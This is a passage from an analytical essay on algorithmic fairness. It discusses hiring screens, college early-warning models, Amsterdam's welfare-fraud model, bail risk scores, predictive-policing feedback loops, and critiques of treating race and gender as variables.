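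The figures have serious limitations. About 60% of applicants gave no race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications and positions. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job or how well the models predicted it. A defender of pymetrics could therefore say that some of the gaps reflect real differences in suitability, and a critic could reply that nobody has shown that the games predict performance at all. The data aren't enough to settle this or to determine whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap.

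### Rejected everywhere

One company screened applicants for 156 employers, so its records also show what happened to people who applied to several of them. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, had warned in earlier papers about *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. She worried that it could lead to *systemic rejection*, in which every employer turns down the same person.

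Some people will fail everywhere through bad luck. If an applicant tries $k$ positions that recommend shares $s_1,\dots,s_k$ of their applicants, and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting no recommendation at all is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

If four positions each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average here, and did so independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all of them. In fact, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate was above the study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

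One cause is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so a single bad performance counted in all of that person's applications to its clients during that time. 42 of the models also served more than one company, so an applicant would get the same score at each, though few people applied to two companies that shared a model.

The researchers compared their results with the economists' 2022 audit of 108 large American firms, in which the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may therefore be peculiar to screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate employers with good judgment would also tend to reject the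 same weak candidates. The researchers concede that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding. A better comparison would send the same real people through several unrelated vendors.

They also had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models, as though each had applied everywhere. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so no one would have been rejected by every model. But few people apply for hundreds of jobs. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

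Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a monoculture does not leave more people out of work. They imagine two firms with one job each and three candidates, A, B and C. If both firms use the same ranking, as in a monoculture, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. C misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and C misses out in 12. C's chance of missing out is one third either way, because there are two jobs and three people.

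Their paper responds to Creel's earlier arguments, not the pymetrics data, but the same point applies to both. If pymetrics had recommended more people, its clients would presumably not have created more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing the first screen is worth much to someone who still doesn't get hired. But the number of jobs doesn't determine how unemployment is spread over time. If the same people are rejected repeatedly, total unemployment stays the same, but some of them stay unemployed for much longer, with the damage to health and savings that Bommasani and colleagues describe.

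Hedden and Raghavan also think a monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect, since one ranking explains every outcome. The pymetrics study is decent evidence for this. Researchers could check hundreds of positions because one company held all the records. However, pymetrics shared the records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other companies from sharing theirs.

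### A college that can't change the model

pymetrics could at least retrain its models. Many public bodies buy software whose workings the seller keeps closed, and if they find it unfair, they can adjust only the scores that come out. Colleges are often in this position with *early-warning systems*, which predict which new students won't finish their course so that advisers can contact them.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested how much such adjustments achieve. They couldn't experiment on a vendor's live system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario, using the same general type of model as the college's software. Treating the replica as a black box, they tried six published corrections on its predictions for 42,138 students. The replica's predictions may not match the real system's.

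If the model flags a student who is doing fine, an adviser wastes an appointment and the student may feel singled out. If it fails to flag a struggling student, nobody gets in touch. Before any correction, the replica missed 56% of the international students who did not finish and 44% of the domestic ones.

| Correction | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Searches for a better cut-off for everybody | Left the gaps largely as they were |
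| Decoupled classifiers | Refits the scores for each group | Changed 23 predictions by age and none by gender or residency |
| Reject option | Reverses borderline predictions to favour one group | Widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses the predictions that look most biased | Missed 84% of struggling women (up from 56%) and 73% of struggling men (up from 41%) |
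| Bias mitigation | Estimates what the prediction would be if the student belonged to another group | Missed 77% of struggling international students |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group to equalise predicted success | Flagged about half of all students |

Modification with bias scores is the clearest example of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, in which dashboard figures converge while students fare no better or worse. The method aimed to recognise successful men and successful women at equal rates. It did this by predicting success for 96% of women and 91% of men, so most of the struggling students were left off the advisers' lists.

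The reject option and bias mitigation went wrong for a simpler reason. The researchers had programmed both to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged. That group was international students, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students. When the researchers instead treated the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged, the reject option nearly halved the gap but missed more struggling domestic students, and bias mitigation had no effect. It is also unclear which group the methods should have favoured, because students predicted to succeed aren't offered help.

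Some of these failures therefore come from the researchers' settings, as does the result in the last row of the table. They set the target for predicted success at 50%, which would flag half of an intake of 3,000 students, or about 100 for each of 15 advisers. A target of 80% would have flagged a fifth of each group, within the 8% to 25% that they consider manageable. They also didn't test what a college could achieve by retraining the model, so the study doesn't show how much of the trouble comes from the closed contract. Even full access to the model wouldn't remove the conflict between definitions of fairness where groups finish at different rates.

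Their case is stronger on problems that no adjustment of scores could fix. The college counts everyone who doesn't finish on time as unsuccessful, whether they failed their exams, ran out of money or transferred. These students need different things from an adviser, and some need nothing. The corrections also did little for very small groups. The test data had 42 students in a category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender the college didn't know. The study's rates imply that 18 of them succeeded and that the model correctly predicted 12 of those successes. Three of the corrections raised that to 13.

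### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam had full control over Smart Check, its model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal came to light. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, because more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

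Amsterdam took more care than most. Rotterdam and the French social security agency had told reporters that they had never tested their own welfare models for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the firm Deloitte, and assessed the effects on human rights. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, says that staff made three further checks after the model flagged anyone, and were trained not to trust it too much. When reporters asked for the code and documents, the city handed over everything at once, which somewhat surprised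 them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

The city consulted the Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded officials to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Officials defined fairness as an equal risk of wrongful investigation for each group. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it in May 2022. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Unusually, officials also ran the same test on their caseworkers and found them biased in the opposite direction.

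The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Past applicants who had made serious errors now counted for less if they had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. The gap by nationality disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. From April to July 2023, the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications.

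| | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, on past cases | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Reweighted model, on past cases | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals, women |

In the pilot, Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved it. Lighthouse found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often as well, which the city had not tested. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. (The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but its description still credits the model with better judgment than staff and more equal treatment.)

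It is uncertain why the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model had learned from people whom officials had already decided to investigate, but the pilot applied it to every applicant, so weights that balanced results in the first population would not necessarily do so in the second. Chance may also have contributed, because 1,600 applications can't have produced many wrongful flags in any one group.

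Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, no better off. He thought the whole project was a mistake, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* for dealing with the causes of discrimination instead of adding a correction afterwards.

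Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to stop it. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff. Part of the answer is that Smart Check was no more accurate than the caseworkers in the pilot, so it offered no benefit to offset its own bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always held that view.

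### What the corrections depended on

The health correction had an advantage over the others because the hospital's records already contained a measure of illness, which suited the programme's purpose better and could be confirmed by laboratory results. Amsterdam had only its officials' findings about people they had chosen to investigate. Reweighting changed how much each finding counted, but it didn't show whom the officials had misjudged or overlooked. The Ontario college's records might have distinguished students who transferred from those who failed, but a college that buys a sealed model can't retrain it on a new target.

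The health correction required control over the model, but control isn't enough. pymetrics had complete control and a stated aim of equal selection rates, and 82 positions still failed. Amsterdam had control, good intentions and far more outside scrutiny, and its corrected model also failed. The city discovered this because it tested the model on real applications before relying on it, with a caseworker judging each one separately.

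By that standard, the health correction is less certain than the 84% figure suggests, because Smart Check's correction also looked successful on past records. There is still good reason to expect the health correction to last longer, because it changed what the model predicted, whereas Amsterdam balanced the errors in one set of cases. A hospital could check by comparing how sick Black and white patients are when the new version selects them.

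A fairness check would have to continue after the first good result, because the verdict can change without anyone rewriting the model. Smart Check went from fair to unfair when it was used on new applicants, and pymetrics's models passed or failed depending on whether someone counted all positions together or each one separately.

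## Can fairness be a property of a model?

Amsterdam's Smart Check passed its fairness test on past cases but failed it in the pilot. On one view, it was a mistake to call the model fair at all. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that a tool inside such a system can't be fair on its own.

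"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" criticizes fairness researchers for abstraction, the habit of describing a program only by its inputs and outputs. Computer science students learn it at the start of their first course, and it lets programmers use the same code to rank loan applicants and defendants. According to the paper, almost all fairness papers considered the model, the data and the predictions but left out the people who act on the predictions.

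These critics had worked on algorithmic fairness themselves. Selbst, a legal scholar, had written with Solon Barocas about how data mining can discriminate. The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two of his co-authors, had helped devise an early method for removing disparate impact from data. The critics call most individual contributions in the field "excellent on their own terms" but object to its general method.

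### Five traps

Selbst and his colleagues describe five mistakes designers can make. One is the *framing trap*, in which the designer models only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a risk score recommends jail for 30 of 100 white defendants and 30 of 100 Black defendants. A judge overrules that recommendation for ten of the white defendants and two of the Black defendants, so 20 white and 28 Black defendants go to jail. The vendor's guarantee of equal treatment holds for the score but not for the judge's decisions, which determine who is jailed.

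The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting it wasn't built for. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Fairness methods also rely on assumptions. A method that equalises selection rates may assume that the groups are alike for the task, which could be reasonable for one job and false for another.

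The *formalism trap* is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so a test based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two. People also argue about what fairness means and change their minds, whereas code fixes one definition.

The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that people behave differently once a tool is in use. Courts punish for at least seven reasons, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. A risk score measures only how dangerous someone is, so judges who see one every day may start to give danger more weight. Defendants can also adapt their answers. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of their friends had been arrested, and they could easily guess which answer would lower their score. After an election, new officials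 might keep people in jail on the basis of a score that was meant to reduce the jail population.

Finally, the *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must involve technology. If a county wants to jail fewer people before trial, it could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime unless there is a strong reason not to. A designer who only works on improving a risk score will never compare it with that policy. Selbst and colleagues recommend checking for this trap first.

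### What judges do with a score

Two randomised experiments show how much the judge matters. Both used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to release the defendant or demand cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on four counties in Utah, where judges decided from the paperwork without a hearing.

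| | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |

In Wisconsin, the PSA was harsher than the judges. Seeing it made them agree with it slightly more often, but they demanded bail about as often as before and made no fewer mistakes. Following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have imposed bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. In Utah, the PSA was far more lenient than the judges, and showing it to them reduced the use of bail by about five percentage points. Differences between the local formulas may explain part of this contrast. A designer who had only the scores could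 not have known that the same instrument would reduce the use of bail in Utah and have almost no effect in Wisconsin.

Kentucky is a still better example of the framing trap. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that the state's introduction of risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, so an auditor who checked each county separately would find nothing wrong. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Suppose releases rise by 20 percentage points in rural counties and 5 in cities. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants live in rural counties, the average gain is 17 points for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants.

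Virginia gave its judges risk scores to use in sentencing, with explicit instructions that the scores were meant to reduce prison populations, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson at Harvard's data science initiative, HDSI (2021). Judges lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores, so total incarceration hardly changed. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety either. In their simulations, following the scores strictly would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened young people's sentences. Judges had often been lenient with the young, whom many people consider less to blame for their crimes. A judge who overrides a score can therefore be making a moral judgment that the designers left out.

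Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a review of the field that such scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. They cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The evidence on race is mixed. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants. The Wisconsin experiment found no significant effect on the accuracy of decisions for white or non-white defendants.

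### Offences nobody recorded

A judge decides how to use a model's score, and police affect which offences enter the data. A gap between the offences committed and those recorded is harder to see than one between the score and the judge's decision.

Take the earlier example of a model that flags 70% of recorded reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Suppose that half of each group really reoffends, but the police record only 200 of the 500 offences in Group B, counting one per person. The other 300 offenders are among the 800 people in Group B whom the records describe as harmless. The model flagged 60 of those 800. If its flags fell on them in proportion, it flagged

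$$60\times\frac{300}{800}=22.5$$

unrecorded offenders, in addition to the 140 recorded ones.

| | Group A | Group B in the records | Group B in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 | 162.5 |
| Harmless people flagged | 150 | 60 | 37.5 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 70% | 70% | 32.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 70% | 81% |

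Both measures in the last two rows are equal across the groups when calculated from the records, but neither is equal when calculated from actual reoffending. A reoffender from Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one from Group B. A gap would remain without the proportional assumption. Even if all 60 apparent false flags in Group B had fallen on unrecorded reoffenders, the model would have flagged only 200 of the group's 500 reoffenders, or 40%.

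No fairness measure can detect this from the court's files, because the files would look the same if Group B had committed only 200 offences and the police had caught them all. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as surveys of crime victims. With a good estimate of how many offences go unrecorded, the auditor can use the arithmetic above to correct the figures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which depend much less on where the police patrol.

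### Records that direct the police

Gaps in crime records do more damage when police also use the records to decide where to look next. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was fairly evenly spread across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added the extra crimes officers would presumably find there, the algorithm predicted even more crime there. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show what happened in any police force.

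Danielle Ensign and four colleagues analysed the mathematics of such loops in 2018. In a simple version, a city divides its patrols between two neighbourhoods in proportion to their recorded crimes, $n_1$ and $n_2$. Each patrol finds $\lambda_1$ crimes on average in the first neighbourhood and $\lambda_2$ in the second. New records then arrive in the ratio

$$n_1\lambda_1 : n_2\lambda_2.$$

If the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, both sets of records grow by the same percentage, so a city that starts with a 60–40 split in its records will, on average, keep that split however much data it collects. If the first neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share of patrols drifts towards 100%. The drift can be very slow. If the first neighbourhood has 10% more crime, the second's records must grow about a thousandfold before the ratio between the two doubles. But if the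 city sends every patrol to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded crime, and counts only the crime those patrols find, the patrols stay there permanently.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction, which gives a discovered crime less weight the more heavily police patrol the place where they found it. In the 60–40 city, dividing the first neighbourhood's new crimes by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4 recovers the true ratio. This works only if a patrol is equally likely to notice a crime in either place. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, two of Ensign's co-authors, published this formal remedy for one ripple effect before they helped name the ripple effect trap.

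### A category error?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, and calls the experience a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He argues that the question "can an algorithm be fair?" has two meanings. The first concerns the algorithm's statistics. He calls this framing a category error and says the answer has little to do with what happens to people. The second concerns the whole system that makes decisions, and he says nobody can answer it by examining the algorithm.

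Narayanan asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Reasonable people would still disagree about whether it is just to jail people for crimes they might commit, and equal error rates don't settle that question. He makes a similar point about hiring. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a job candidate, a video-analysis tool called Retorio gave the same video a much higher score. Software like that might treat every race alike and pass a bias audit, but Narayanan thinks it would still demean the people who have to perform for it, who are mostly applying for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. A fairness measure for one tool can't show that the engineers who build it seldom have to be screened this way themselves.

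"Category error" seems too strong, though. Car safety depends on the driver and the road, but engineers still have good reason to test the brakes. A hospital could have used the software's cost predictions to plan its budget without wronging anyone, so Narayanan is right that whether the software is fair depends on how it is used. But once the hospital used the scores to choose patients, researchers found the fault by examining the scores. Narayanan allows that fairness measures can work as diagnostics, but he objects to treating them as constraints that a system only has to satisfy.

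He also co-wrote a broader attack, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The researchers found 47 real applications in 387 articles, reports and similar documents, and checked seven objections against the eight applications they considered most consequential. One objection is that a good prediction needn't lead to a good decision. The Ontario college had this problem, since some of the students it might correctly flag needed nothing from an adviser. Other objections are that the recorded outcome is often not what anyone cares about, that people's futures are hard to predict, and that those affected can't contest the result.

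Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they write that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". They therefore need to persuade a court only that prediction doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that vendors promise, not that it is unjust. Placing the burden of proof on the developer seems sensible when a government wants to jail people or cut off their benefits. But it leaves open how to make these decisions in the meantime, and the usual alternative is a person making predictions in private.

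### What defenders can say

The critics accept the reply that every inquiry leaves something out, including a sociologist's account of a courtroom. *Abstracted Away* (2026), an essay by researchers who describe feeling alienated in AI research, distinguishes grounded abstraction, where people choose what to omit with a purpose in mind, from ungrounded abstraction, which removes details critical to what they are modelling. Selbst and colleagues say that a designer can't include everything, and ask for at least one social element alongside the technical one. For bail, the studies of Kentucky and Virginia suggest that the judge is the first social element to include.

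Human decisions also suffer from most of these defects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In New York, judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Police officers were returning to the same neighbourhoods, and filling the records with what they found, long before software sent them there. So finding a trap in a model is not by itself a reason to prefer a judge. A judge does have one advantage on the formalism trap, because a defence lawyer can argue with her about what fairness requires in the case before her.

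The most interesting reply is that formal methods can study what happens after the decision. In 2018 Lydia Liu and four colleagues asked whether fairness constraints in lending help the people they are meant to help. Suppose an applicant will repay with probability $p$, and that repaying raises their credit score by 75 points while defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan changes their score on average by

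$$75p-150(1-p)=225p-150,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. Suppose also that a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, so that left to itself it lends only when $p$ is above 0.8. A rule that requires equal lending rates makes the bank go further down its list in the poorer group. New borrowers with a 75% chance of repaying gain about 19 points on average, but those with a 50% chance lose about 38. The same constraint can therefore help a group or harm it, depending on how far down the list it reaches. Liu's team proved general results of this kind for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their model covers only one round of lending and takes the credit-scoring rules as given.

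The Utah researchers make a similar correction for bail. A risk score estimates the chance that someone will be arrested again if released. Imai and colleagues point out that this estimate combines people whom bail would stop from reoffending with people who would reoffend anyway. A 60% risk could mean 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second, or the reverse, and bail would prevent five times as many crimes in the first case. For some low-risk people, bail might cause a crime that release would have avoided. Their proposed "triage score" would account for all four possibilities, but they haven't built one for any court. They also show that the best policy depends on how much one regrets jailing someone unnecessarily.

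Several of the critics have joined this work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) has Lydia Liu as its first author, and its 35 authors include Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Venkatasubramanian.

Formal work may also be useful to people who don't want the system at all. In 2020 Rediet Abebe and five colleagues, including Barocas and Jon Kleinberg, described four roles for computing in social change:

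- as a *diagnostic*, it measures a social problem precisely
- as a *formalizer*, it forces an institution to state its goals
- as a *rebuttal*, it shows what technology cannot do
- as a *synecdoche*, it draws attention to an old injustice through a new example of it

The impossibility theorems rebut any vendor who promises every kind of fairness at once. Because of COMPAS, many people who had never thought about bail read about it. Narayanan agrees that algorithmic bias brought new attention to inequality, but adds that hiring vendors learned to advertise their bias audits while avoiding independent tests of whether their products work.

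### Which traps can a better model fix?

The framing trap is mostly an error of method. The Wisconsin and Utah experiments avoided it by testing the judge and the score together, and other institutions could do the same. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) want engineers to start earlier, when they write the software's requirements, by looking for sources of unfairness throughout a process, including its human steps.

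Avoiding the portability trap means giving up some portability. A county can test a risk score on its own defendants with its own judges, but the result may not hold in the next county, and each new test costs money. Auditors also need to know people's race or sexuality, which many would rather not disclose, and they find only the disparities they think to look for.

Better models can account for ripple effects that people have foreseen. Ensign's correction works because patrols affect records in a known way, and Liu's calculation works because the rules for credit scores are known. Neither method could predict that a new government would use a score for the opposite purpose. Unrecorded offences are missing evidence, and a better model trained on the same records would only reproduce those records more faithfully.

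Better mathematics can't fully remove the formalism trap. Mathematics can show that two definitions of fairness conflict, but not which one to use. Once people have chosen, they can use a formula to enforce their choice, and they can change it later if somebody has recorded it. But no set of error rates amounts to a right to a hearing, so a court has to provide that right separately, whatever model it uses.

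Anyone whose job is only to compare models is limited by solutionism, because the comparison leaves out the option of building nothing. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) reviewed 25 papers from the humanities and social sciences, seven of which argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, should not be built at all. Refusing to build a technology isn't among the approaches it lists from 45 reviews of software fairness. Numbers can still help people decide whether to use a model. In a survey that Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short time in jail does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, a county shouldn't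 use a risk score to decide whom to detain, even if the score has equal error rates across groups.

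## Can race and gender be treated as variables?

Comparing error rates across groups requires data on each person's group. In the COMPAS dispute, the racial labels came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "Other". Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) write in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that they asked Jeff Larson of ProPublica how the county had assigned these categories, and he didn't know. Some police forces ask people their race, while others copy state records or let an officer judge by eye. A person's recorded race can even differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

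### More than one race per person

Hanna and colleagues argue that "race" is a single name for several measurements. The race someone reports on a form may differ from the race a police officer sees or an employer infers from a surname. Researchers studying police stops need the officer's guess, because it could influence the stop, whereas those studying voting need people's own answers.

The race a person reports can also change with their circumstances. The sociologists Saperstein and Penner found that people who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to describe themselves as belonging to a darker racial group. If so, imprisonment would change the racial data that auditors use to judge prisons. Benthall and Haynes (2018) note in *Racial categories in machine learning* that other researchers attribute the finding to measurement error.

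Both papers also describe race as a relation between people that institutions produce and maintain, not as a property of individuals. American citizenship law, for example, restricted naturalisation by race until 1952. In 1922 the courts refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later they refused it to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, because he was not white, although he was Caucasian. The racial labels in a dataset began as ranks like these, even though they look like descriptions of a physical trait such as eye colour.

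Equalising a rate across groups ignores the social hierarchy between them, since the formula is the same whichever group has been dominant. Wang (2025) makes a related complaint in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that researchers measure and correct racism in the same way as sexism, ageism and ableism. The history of these hierarchies affects who counts as a member of each group and what a gap between the groups is evidence of, though it doesn't change how many harmless people a model flags.

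Gender has similar problems. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers, published in seven leading venues between 1995 and 2017, on software that guesses gender from pictures. According to Vice, more than 90% treated gender as binary and more than 70% as fixed for life. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical. If the people who labelled the test pictures also went by appearance, software that classifies a trans woman as a man can be scored as correct.

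*Gender Shades* used skin tone because racial labels are unstable, but Hanna and colleagues point out that it did not take the same care with gender. Its finding about darker-skinned women still stands, but it could not produce results for people outside its two gender categories.

### The same person with a different race

Most fairness measures compare groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with herself. By their definition, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had her race been different:

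$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid X=x,\,A=a)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid X=x,\,A=a).$$

Here $A$ is the protected attribute, $X$ is everything else on record, and $\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}$ is what the prediction would have been if this person's attribute had been $a'$.

Checking this requires a theory of what race affects. Kusner and colleagues draw theirs as a *causal diagram*, which has a box for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In their example, a law school predicts applicants' first-year grades. Arrows run from race and sex to college grades, the entrance exam score and first-year grades. Boxes for hidden variables represent whatever else shapes those results.

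Suppose an exam score is 150 plus a hidden personal part, minus 5 points for members of Group B because they went to worse schools. An applicant from Group B scores 152, so her hidden part is 7. In Group A she would have scored 157. A model that uses the exam score gives her different predictions in the two cases, so it fails the test even if it isn't given her race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) describes one way to pass, which is to train the model only on the hidden parts, since hers would be 7 in either group.

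The model then treats her like someone from Group A who scored 157. If whatever lowered her score by five points also lowers her law school grades, the model will predict those grades less accurately, so anyone who wants the best predictions for everyone will dislike it.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the approach because it makes people's assumptions explicit. Someone who thinks the exam treats all races alike can erase that arrow and argue about it. But in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) identify an implicit assumption that the person's other features stay the same when her race changes. Under this assumption, our applicant would still have her 7 if she had grown up as a member of another race.

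### Is anybody left to compare?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this comparison rests on a mistake about what race and sex are. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. For example, maths might admit 60% of its applicants and history 20%, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women apply to maths and the rest apply to history, the overall admission rates are 44% and 35%.

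The computer scientist Judea Pearl diagrams admissions with one arrow from sex directly to admission and another path through choice of department. He treats the direct arrow as the discrimination. One could measure it by holding the department fixed and changing only the sex on the application form.

Such a diagram presupposes *modularity*, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism. So cutting the arrow from sex to department choice would leave everything else unchanged, including what sex is.

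Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that race and gender can be treated as variables, because some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it consists of as a social status. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule, and if one hydrogen atom is removed, what remains isn't water. Practices help make up a religion in the same way. One Catholic can skip Mass and still be a Catholic, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something else. Similarly, where people think of maths as male, part of being a woman is that others expect you to study something else.

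If that is right, taking away all these features leaves only a physical trait, which they argue can't explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. She is irrational and unfair, but this isn't like rejecting women, because earlobes have no social meaning. Discrimination against women is distinctive because of the social pattern that the diagram has moved into other boxes.

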